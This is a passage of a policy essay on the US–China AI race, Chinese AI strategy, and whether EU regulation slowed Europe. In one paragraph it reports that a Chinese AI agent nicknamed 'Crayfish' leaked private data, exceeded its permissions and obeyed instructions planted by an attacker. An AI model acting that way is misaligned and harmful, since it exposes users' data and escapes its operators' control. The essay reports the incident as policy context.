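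The other part of the case concerns the speed of decisions. The American air force colonel John Boyd argued that a fighter who observes and decides faster makes the opponent respond to a situation that has already changed. If Chinese staff officers with AI could plan a strike in minutes, a better American plan that took hours might arrive too late to matter. A system that is usually right could then beat a slower, more reliable one.

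But an unreliable system can also leave a force weaker than having none. If every unit runs the same model, all of them share its mistakes, and an enemy who learns how to fool it can do so everywhere. Replacing models within a month of release leaves testers less than a month to find such faults. Soldiers who watch a system fail may also stop using it, so haste could slow the adoption that Hegseth wants. The July 2025 action plan had already said that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence.

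Learning from failure works best where failure does little harm and is easy to see. Somebody can correct a bad memo drafted by GenAI.mil, and a failed simulation wastes an afternoon. With Agent Network, an error in choosing a target may kill people, and nobody may ever find out it was an error because the target has been destroyed. It would make sense to move quickly on office software and simulation and slowly on strikes. Hegseth set one rule for all three, and gave no estimates to show that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of moving too fast.

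### The answers to Amodei

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei called for a slower pace, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly defended the White House's position in Washington, saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". If China pulled away in AI, he said, nothing else would matter, including the defence budget. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was aiming at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

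In his reply to Amodei, Trump said that the United States was ahead of every other country in AI "by a lot" and told critics not to kill the golden goose, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. A day earlier, he had said that "we can put guardrails", without saying which.

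Trump's claim of a large lead is in tension with his refusal to slow down, because a large lead leaves room for caution. The two are consistent only if regulation would use up the whole lead, and he gave no figure for the size of the lead or for how much regulation would reduce it. Bessent's alarm fits better with a narrow lead.

WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. But he also wanted "some guardrails", and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders to agree on them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He mostly objects to hasty lawmaking. This objection has some force, because a law written in a panic may burden companies without making anyone safer, but it applies much more to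 a moratorium than to, say, letting outside evaluators into the laboratories.

Vance told the *New York Post* that America was in an AI arms race with China, then spoke mostly about the AI companies' motives, according to a Romanian summary of the interview (Arvinte, 2026, *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*). He said their pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and asked whether they wanted rules that would shelter them from antitrust law or let them act as a cartel. He saw no evidence that AI would destroy humanity and worried more about its slow invasion of privacy. The antitrust point deserves an answer, because competitors who agree to slow down together are agreeing to restrict what they make.

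Sacks, by now co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were so frightening. He supported that decision but said they should stop pretending to need permission, and he suspected that they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. His reply is hard to reconcile with the argument that hesitation loses the race. Anthropic and OpenAI build many of the best American models, so if slowing down loses the race, it does so whether they slow down by choice or by law. Sacks was defending the companies' freedom, and his reply had little to do with China.

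Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination, which a company cannot provide alone. By early October Bessent had moved partway towards this. He was still criticising "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

The administration has also been willing to trade away some of the advantage it calls decisive. Jones notes that in 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip with reduced capabilities, to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. One can defend the sale on commercial grounds, but the decision is odd for a government that believes nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

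### Who gains from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, shares Vance's suspicion of them but draws the opposite conclusion. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that the biggest firms benefit from talk of a race with China. A company that presents itself as a national champion can ask for public money, cheap energy, fast permits and relief from regulation, and can say that any attempt to break it up would help China.

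Both suspicions can be right, because companies can ask for rules that hurt small competitors and for exemptions that help themselves. But neither is evidence of whether AI is dangerous or whether China would overtake a slower America. It is more useful to ask whom a particular measure would help or hurt. Barring states from holding developers responsible for other people's crimes plainly helps developers. A slowdown could hurt them, and Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. He took their call for a slowdown as a sign of "a hoax", The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports, but it could equally be a sign that they are worried.

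Americans have cared less about speed than their government has. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China, surveyed a little over 3,000 adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while nine per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The survey predates the cyberattacks of 2026 and did not measure how much delay people would accept. Bessent thinks technology companies have explained themselves badly and that Americans need to understand what AI does for them.

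## What is China trying to win?

American officials justify their hurry by pointing to what China would do if they paused. Chinese leaders speak with the same urgency as Bessent or Hegseth, but mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and about making China independent of American chips. They seldom mention building superhuman AI, let alone building it first.

### A fear of falling behind

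Xi Jinping was warning against hesitation before AI was a Chinese priority. In July 2013, eight months after he became Party leader, he urged researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of scientific competition, according to *习近平关于科技创新论述摘编*, a Party collection of his remarks on innovation. In September he told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, that technological competition was like rowing against the current, where anyone who stops advancing drifts back. In November, at a military university, he said that international competition had always been a race of time and speed, and that whoever saw things early and moved fast could control the commanding heights. The English phrase is from China Daily's *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology* (2021), the official version of a 2016 speech.

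The fear has a historical source. In his June 2014 speech to the national academies of science and engineering, *在中国科学院第十七次院士大会、中国工程院第十二次院士大会上的讲话*, Xi said that after the Opium War countries with smaller economies, populations and territories had repeatedly defeated China, and he named backward technology as one of the causes. He said historic opportunities pass quickly, so once leaders have thought a major decision through they must take it, or they may miss the moment and be worse off later. Latecomers also have to compete under rules that others have written, while a country that enters a new field at the start can help write them.

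Xi already believed that technology determines a country's rank and that moving early is an advantage. But the hesitation he had in mind was slow reform and a habit of copying others, and had little to do with safety. In Shanghai in May 2014 he said that waiting and watching would not do, but added that nobody can finish overnight what takes science ten thousand years. Three months later he told economic policymakers that China needed "asymmetric" strengths of its own and should not simply do whatever developed countries did. A government that follows this advice does not have to race American companies to AGI.

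Xi used a story about a map to illustrate what he wanted, arguing that knowledge does a country no good if nobody uses it. In 1708 the Qing court had Western missionaries start mapping the empire. After ten years they had produced a map more advanced than any other of its kind, but the court locked it away. The missionaries took their material home and published it, and for a long time Westerners knew China's geography better than the Chinese did.

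### From catching up to leading

The State Council, China's cabinet, turned these ideas into a programme for AI in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). According to the legal news site China Justice Observer (2017), the plan's goals were for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's most advanced by 2020, for Chinese scientists to make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and for China's theory, technology and applications to generally lead the world by 2030.

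The planners also wanted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. It was already worth 1.2 trillion yuan (about $170 billion) in 2025, according to *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Party journal *Qiushi* and a state research institute. The definition of "core" is flexible, however, and it is harder to judge whether China is on course to lead the world in AI theory.

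In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. Xi told his colleagues to face the gaps between China and the leaders, to master advanced chips and basic software, and to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In Georgetown University's translation, Xi calls on China to "seize this critical moment". *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, a *China Daily* article (Cao, 2025), uses "first-mover advantage" instead. The Chinese idiom (抢占先机) means roughly to grab an opportunity before others do, so the English phrase is weak evidence that Xi thinks an early lead in AI lasts.

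In January 2026 Xi called AI an epoch-making transformation and asked for a "whole-of-nation" effort, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026). But he also warned provincial governments against imposing AI tools uniformly and against reckless spending, which had already left data centres with idle computing power. That same month, Hegseth told his commanders that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

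The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy from 2026 to 2030, followed in March. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. He finds the new plan strikingly similar to the American action plan because both governments want to speed up AI development and adoption, and both describe a strategic contest. The Chinese plan does so with military phrases about storming fortified positions. The two governments differ most over the role of the state. The Trump administration wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Chinese planners want to organise chips, computing networks and a national data market.

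In 2013 Xi Jinping asked scientists to seize the commanding heights of scientific competition. By October 2025 the goal had shifted, and the Communist Party's Central Committee called for seizing the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications.

### The "AI+" programme

The main instrument for doing so is "AI+", which the State Council launched in August 2025 to push AI into the rest of the economy and society. *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*, a Bank of China research note (Xu, 2025), names science, industry, public welfare and government among the priority fields. The State Council's list also includes consumption and international cooperation. The council wants AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are less demanding than they sound if a phone with a built-in assistant counts.

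China's government relies more on money than on orders. Experts writing for DigiChina say it plans to buy computing services itself and to lower their cost for small firms. The Finance Ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 per cent advantage when officials compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips, and some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, argues that the state makes it profitable for firms to do what it wants rather than telling them which models to build. Zhipu AI adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts had come to depend on doing so.

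Guo and colleagues give a heavy equipment factory in Shandong as an example of success. An AI system there now reads blueprints, plans production and checks quality. Designing the production process for a new product used to take several senior engineers weeks, and now the factory does it within 72 hours. The share of good products has also risen by five percentage points. Guo and colleagues see a strategic advantage in such factories as well, because heavy use generates data that improves the models. They argue that whoever has the most uses will set the standards for how everybody uses AI.

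China has chosen to compete on diffusion, and it could still lose. A showcase factory in a Party journal is weak evidence about the average one. Chinese organisations also use the cloud, meaning computing power rented from large shared data centres, less than American ones do. The rates are about 28 per cent in China and roughly 60 per cent in the United States, according to a state-backed think tank cited by Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina. Schaefer attributes the gap to state-owned firms and government agencies that have kept their computing on their own premises. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University adds that Chinese breakthroughs often happen in state universities, far from the companies that could sell them.

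### How Chinese officials rate their own position

Yu Xiaohui runs the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the same state-backed think tank. In *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, a May article for *Qiushi*, Yu (2026) writes that new versions of the best models now arrive every few weeks instead of every few months, and that leading Chinese firms can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two of these cycles. It is safer to read this as a claim about individual techniques, since outside estimates put the overall American lead at months rather than weeks.

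Yu puts much of his hope in efficiency. He thinks more computing power still improves models, but with diminishing returns, which helps a country short of advanced chips. By his account, the price of running a mainstream model has fallen by 99 per cent in three years, and each fall creates new uses. Guo and colleagues likewise say that DeepSeek-V4 performs comparably to the world's best models at less than 1 per cent of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They think China has a critical period in which to move from keeping pace with the leader to leading. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an August essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argues that models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 have strengthened the perception that China is no longer merely catching up.

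All these writers have reason to encourage their readers. Still, Yu and the survey team choose to measure China by price, openness and use, the areas where a chip shortage hurts it least.

### Development and security together

Official doctrine pairs development with security. At the April 2025 session Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies. Three months later Premier Li Qiang announced an international plan that also pairs development with security, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025).

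A blunter slogan also circulates in Chinese policy debates: failing to develop is itself the greatest insecurity. It is the closest Chinese equivalent of the hesitation argument. Xinhua's account of the April session does not include the slogan, so it doesn't support quoting it as Xi's conclusion there. The Chinese word for security, 安全, also means safety, and officials use it for everything from reliable software to the Party's hold on power.

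This breadth helps to explain what China regulates in practice. The Cyberspace Administration, which also oversees online censorship, enforces the main rules.

| Rule | In force since | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that can sway public opinion, and let users switch off personal recommendations |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that can sway opinion |
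| Labelling | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's hidden data |

For a chatbot, the assessment mostly tests what it will say. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in a set it ought to refuse. It must also answer nearly all the questions in another set, so that a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

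These rules apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without triggering them. Regulators also dropped a requirement that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data before the generative AI rules took effect. Angela Zhang, a law professor, explains in DigiChina that Chinese regulators often let a technology spread and step in once harm becomes visible. In other cases, they write rules early because companies need them. Chinese robotaxis, which could not operate without new rules on liability and insurance, now run in more than 20 cities, compared with six for commercial services in the United States.

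China's record weakens the argument some Americans make that compulsory checks lose races. Chinese developers have needed approval before releasing public chatbots since 2023, and this did not stop them from catching up. In January 2025, DeepSeek matched an OpenAI model within four months of its release. Chinese developers might have moved faster without the rules, and the political test they face takes less work than a thorough search for dangerous capabilities.

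Chinese officials have paid some attention to other dangers. Yu warns that a popular AI agent nicknamed "Crayfish" showed how such programs can leak private data, exceed their permissions and obey instructions planted by an attacker. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke in The Wire China. They also note that in February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

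### Is China racing to superhuman AI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make the best-known case that China is not racing to build AGI. They argue that the race is real but that American companies are running it against one another. The Chinese advisers who doubt that AGI is near think today's methods are a promising step towards it but probably not enough to reach it, and it is unclear whether the country's top leaders want AGI. The leaders do want to move the economy away from cheap exports, and AI that works in a factory next year is more useful for that than a superhuman system whose arrival date is uncertain.

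The plans of 2026 mostly support this. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, notes in DigiChina that the government's annual work report did not mention AGI. The five-year plan only encourages the "exploration" of paths towards 通用人工智能. Costigan reads this as "general-purpose AI", a description of what a tool can be used for, whereas American definitions of AGI emphasize humanlike intelligence. But 通用人工智能 is also the ordinary Chinese term for AGI, so the wording doesn't show which meaning the planners intended. The Politburo had used the same term in April 2023, when it told officials to take the development of such AI seriously.

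The evidence that China is trying to build AGI comes mainly from companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to build it. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

The state pays for much of what these companies need. It set up a 344-billion-yuan chip fund in 2024 and a 60-billion-yuan AI fund in early 2025. The spending shows that the government considers AI important, but it is weaker evidence of the government's goal, because a country that wanted only better factories and its own chips would also need both funds.

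Some official writing from 2026 fits the American story better than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's 2025 article suggests. Yu describes AI as moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" and treats this mainly as an opportunity. Guo and colleagues admire a laboratory where a model got much better at hard programming problems by criticising its own work, with no human involved. Neither article is a plan for an intelligence explosion, but Party writers now present self-improvement to officials as good news, and it is the mechanism that makes some Americans expect such an explosion.

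The Chinese state probably has no crash programme to build superhuman AI, but several Chinese companies are trying to build it with the state's help. This distinction matters to people who want an American crash programme because they believe a Chinese one already exists. It matters less to the hesitation argument, whose third premise is that rivals will not slow down if we do, because a company trying to match every American model will keep going whatever its government thinks of AGI. The Chinese government could also change its mind, as advisers who doubted in 2025 that AGI was near have since seen AI solve famous mathematical problems.

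### Giving models away

Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, and Xi has made this part of his foreign policy. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reports that he called open models a "historic opportunity" there and warned that unequal access to AI was creating "new historical injustices". Moonshot unveiled what it called the world's biggest open model at the same conference.

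The policy began as good business. Sun points out that a company short of computing power can sensibly give its model away and compete on efficiency. Guo and colleagues say that openness also lets Chinese developers benefit from the work of programmers around the world, who improve and build on their models. Their paper puts the Chinese share of open-model downloads at 17.1 per cent in 2025, far below the 41 per cent Kumari cites. The two counts presumably cover different periods or sets of models, and neither measures how many of the downloaded models people use.

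Some Chinese scholars would push harder. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University, borrows Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside, and wants China to win over the rest of the world before the rich countries. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di recommends using state subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

Open weights give China little leverage over the countries that use them. A ministry in Kenya that downloads a Chinese model can keep using it even if relations with China worsen, because China can't switch it off. China does gain goodwill, familiarity and influence over technical habits, but it would have more power if those countries depended on its chips, data centres or paid services. The openness also may not last, since the five-year plan leaves Alibaba and others free to keep their best models closed.

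In July 2025 Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Xi had told the Politburo in April that China should help poorer countries build their technology and should push for common rules and standards "at an early date". An international organisation could do both, and it would also give China a place among those who write the rules of a new field, which Xi had asked for in 2014.

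Poorer countries might join for a simpler reason, the fear of being shut out. Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Feng (2025) in *Prof. YAO Xu on Global AI Shifts and China's Strategic Role* that countries have only a few years to prevent a permanent divide. Those that fail to act now, Yao said, risk "being left behind as US-China dominance solidifies".

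## Did regulation put Europe behind, and what do other trailing countries do?

The European Union is the usual example of a place that put caution first and fell behind. Vance used its data protection law as a warning in Paris, and plenty of Europeans agree with him. Europe does trail. In 2024 American developers produced 40 large foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on), Chinese developers 15 and European developers three, according to *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025). If regulation explains most of that gap, the gap is strong evidence for the fourth premise of the hesitation argument, that caution slows a country appreciably.

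### Draghi's diagnosis

The best-known account of Europe's weakness is *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive. It traces most of the productivity gap with the United States to the technology sector. Outside that sector, productivity grew about as fast in Europe as in the United States between 2000 and 2019. Europe had missed the internet boom long before large language models existed. Car companies have dominated corporate research spending in Europe for twenty years, while in the United States software companies overtook carmakers and drug companies.

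| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large foundation models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of global funding for AI start-ups | 61% | 17% | 6% |
| Share of venture capital funds raised worldwide | 52% | 40% | 5% |
| Research institutions in the world's top 50 | 21 | 15 | 3 |

Draghi blames regulation. He counts around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Many of the laws tell companies in advance how to behave instead of punishing harm afterwards. Large companies, often American, can afford to comply, but the burden may deter Europeans from starting new ones.

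But Draghi puts at least as much weight on Europe's fragmented market. A start-up that expands from Lyon to Munich faces a different company law, tax system and insolvency regime. He wants a "28th regime", a single set of rules that a company could choose in place of the 27 national ones. Here he objects to differing rules more than strict ones, much as the White House objects to fifty states each setting their own.

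Fragmentation also helps to explain the shortage of venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of them. Draghi thinks European start-ups raise less money partly because they can't easily sell across Europe and so have less use for it, although people often say that the lack of money is what keeps them small. *The future of European competitiveness* counts 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 of which moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Companies can also come under foreign ownership while their staff stay in Europe. Google bought DeepMind, Europe's best AI laboratory, in 2014, four years before the data protection law took effect.

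Of the causes of Europe's lag, high energy prices have the least to do with caution about AI. European companies paid two to three times American electricity prices in 2024, mainly because Europe has little oil and gas of its own, though taxes and market rules also raise prices. Draghi says power makes up as much as 40 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. An American operator that paid half the European price for electricity, with otherwise identical costs, would therefore spend up to a fifth less on running its data centre.

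Nobody has worked out how much of the AI gap each cause accounts for, and it may not be possible because the causes reinforce one another. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025), the European Commission called a lack of innovation the root cause, with expensive energy and heavy regulation as further burdens.

### What the data protection law cost

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using information about people in the EU, and to correct or delete it on request. Companies that break the law can be fined up to 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed economists' studies of the GDPR and found that most, though not all, showed harm to firms. He also warned that a suitable control group is hard to find.

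The evidence on venture capital looks the most damaging to the GDPR. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared deals in Europe and America from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR, the number of monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1 per cent relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For ventures that relied heavily on data, the fall was about 31 per cent. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

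That is a large effect, but the study covers less than a year after the law took effect and ends three months before Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI. A frontier laboratory needs a few enormous investments, which a count of deals barely measures. More relevantly, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that after the GDPR, American investors were less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone. A young laboratory would want investors willing to do either.

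The most dramatic estimate comes from a study of phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition, so it probably overestimated the exits, and that other changes might explain them better. Even if the estimate is right, it may not apply to frontier AI models, which are very different from, for example, a torch app that collected too much data.

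The effect on profits was small. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) used accounts from 276,638 companies in 31 countries to compare companies in industries that sell a lot to European consumers with those in industries that sell little. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 per cent, but their sales did not fall, and the effect faded after about a year. Frey and Presidente don't insist that the GDPR was the cause. They also left out EU companies, to avoid confusing the law's effects with those of other shocks to the European economy. Their result therefore concerns the cost to foreign companies of selling to Europeans, and can't show that European companies fell behind foreign ones.

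In his 2025 speech, Draghi said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 per cent compared with American ones. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar estimate of 22 per cent, based on seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider. After the law, European firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms and used 15 per cent less computing. Draghi did not mention that total production costs rose far less, by 0.6 per cent in software and less than 0.2 per cent in services and manufacturing, because data is a small part of what most firms spend.

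A frontier developer spends far more of its budget on data and computing than an ordinary software firm, so 0.6 per cent is probably too low for it. Legal uncertainty can also cause delays. In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator objected, and it did not start until 2025. But the GDPR covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, such as Meta, as well as European ones, so it explains why products arrive late in Europe better than it explains why Europe has so few developers.

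The most direct evidence on AI in these studies comes from patents. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, sorted AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 by how much data the methods need. After the GDPR, applicants who sold more in Europe shifted towards methods that need less data. The law also appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall and strengthened established firms, according to VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025). The Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation* cites another study that put the loss at 10.8 per cent of AI patents. This is real evidence of harm to AI research, but it is doubtful how far it applies to frontier models, because their developers keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them.

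There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study, so countries can only be compared roughly. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 to let companies train AI on protected works in most circumstances, and its 2025 AI law has no fines. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has no general AI law. Neither country has a domestically owned company among the leaders. China requires approval for public chatbots, yet it comes second to America. Light rules alone don't produce a frontier laboratory, though Europe's rules may still have done damage. America and China both have a huge home market and a great deal of capital.

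### The AI Act came after the gap

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is harder to blame for Europe's lag than the GDPR, because the gap was already wide when the Act's first rules applied. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, and its rules apply in stages, with the first bans from February 2025 and the first duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by Draghi's 2024 count, about 70 per cent of the foundation models developed since 2017 were American.

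Investors react to laws before they apply. In the venture capital study, deals for companies that sell to consumers fell between the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018. The AI Act could likewise have done some damage from April 2021, when the Commission proposed it. But OpenAI had published GPT-3, which led much of the industry to build bigger models, the year before.

Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance for a "high-risk" AI system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. A firm without a quality management system would also have to set one up, which the Commission's consultants thought could cost as much as €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, used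 the same research to predict that the rules would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. The consultants objected that it had misused their highest figure, which applied only to high-risk systems from firms without an existing quality management system.

These forecasts all concern a draft law and its effect on software for particular uses. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have other duties, such as documenting the model, testing it for serious risks and reporting incidents. In his 2024 report, Draghi expected a single training run to cost $1 billion before long, and the paperwork costs little by comparison. Most of the major developers signed the Commission's code of practice on these duties, which they probably would not have done if it threatened their business.

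### More computing, later rules

The EU's first response was a plan to build more computing capacity. In the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", alongside smaller centres built around public supercomputers. Each gigafactory would be a data centre for training large models, with more than 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission also wanted to triple Europe's data centre capacity within about seven years.

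This addresses Europe's severe shortage of compute but not its fragmentation, which may hamper the effort. Draghi cites a discouraging precedent, an earlier European semiconductor programme that spread €8 billion of public money over 68 projects in 14 countries. Japan, by contrast, put $12 billion into a single chipmaker, Rapidus, which aimed for mass production by 2027. Draghi also thinks industrial uses of AI matter more than raw computing power. European firms hold over half the world market for industrial automation, yet only about 10 per cent of European manufacturers used AI in 2024.

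The second response was to delay the rules. More than 40 European chief executives had asked for a pause in the AI Act, and in September 2025 Draghi backed one for the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. A Commission official answered that a pause was "not on the table", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but two months later the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators settled the terms in May 2026, and the changes came into force on 27 July.

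| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as systems for hiring, education, policing and border control | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Built into products that safety laws already cover | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Supporters had a practical reason that had little to do with a race. As Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. Supporters also say that European firms are already slow to adopt AI.

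Over 120 civil society groups opposed the wider package, which also affected the GDPR, as a historic retreat on digital rights. Critics of the delay say that people rejected for jobs by an algorithm will wait longer for protection, and that companies that prepared on time lose out to those that lobbied. Germany won an exemption for AI in machinery after its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pressed for one, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Another worry is that moving a deadline so late leaves companies uncertain, because they may expect the next one to move too.

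The amendment loosened parts of the law but strengthened others. It banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It also gave a larger role to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2026, allowing it to demand information from the models' developers, evaluate the models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

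The EU relaxed its rules on using AI and kept its rules on building the most powerful models. This is a reasonable choice for a region with three large models to America's 40. Europe stands to gain from using AI faster, and most of the developers that the Commission can now fine are American.

### Build, adopt or trade

Other countries without a leading laboratory have much the same problem as Europe, but with fewer people and less money. They have broadly three options, and most governments combine them.

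South Korea is trying hardest to build a national model. In August 2025 its government picked five teams, supplied them with chips and data, and asked for models at least 95 per cent as good as the world's best. It planned to eliminate teams until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped two teams. One was led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, and was dropped because its model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. A general AI law took effect in South Korea the same month, so the government evidently thinks it can regulate AI and build it at the same time.

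One reason to build a national model is that the army and the tax office can keep using it if a foreign supplier raises prices or cuts them off. It may also handle Korean better. But Draghi's report says that the cost of training a frontier model has grown two- to threefold every year. The target of 95 per cent of frontier performance also rises every few months. The model must beat free open-weight ones too, which is presumably why Naver's engineers borrowed from one. Even then, the protection from foreign suppliers is incomplete, because the Korean teams depend on American chips.

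Britain has focused more on adoption. In January 2025 its government accepted a plan to spread AI through public services and build more computing capacity, and it has since signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their models. If most of AI's economic benefit comes from using it, Britain can get much of that benefit without paying to train its own models.

Adopting AI takes longer than buying a subscription, however. In 2023, 30 per cent of large EU businesses used AI but only 7 per cent of small and medium-sized ones did. Draghi thinks size matters because large firms can spread the fixed costs and have more data. Adopters can also use only what the supplier chooses to release. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, a bank or hospital outside that group could not buy access.

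The United Arab Emirates offers money, energy and land in exchange for access to advanced chips. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and Emirati governments announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Emirates host some of the world's scarcest equipment without having designed it, on terms that US officials can change.

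### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the American government turned this kind of bargain into a coalition, Pax Silica, with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Australia. The coalition is meant to make the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI less dependent on countries that might use it as leverage. The State Department said it did not mean to isolate anyone. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the aim as competing with China, and says Washington seems to have chosen members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, Britain and Israel design certain kinds of chip, and India has engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals. At least three members have pledged money from their sovereign wealth funds.

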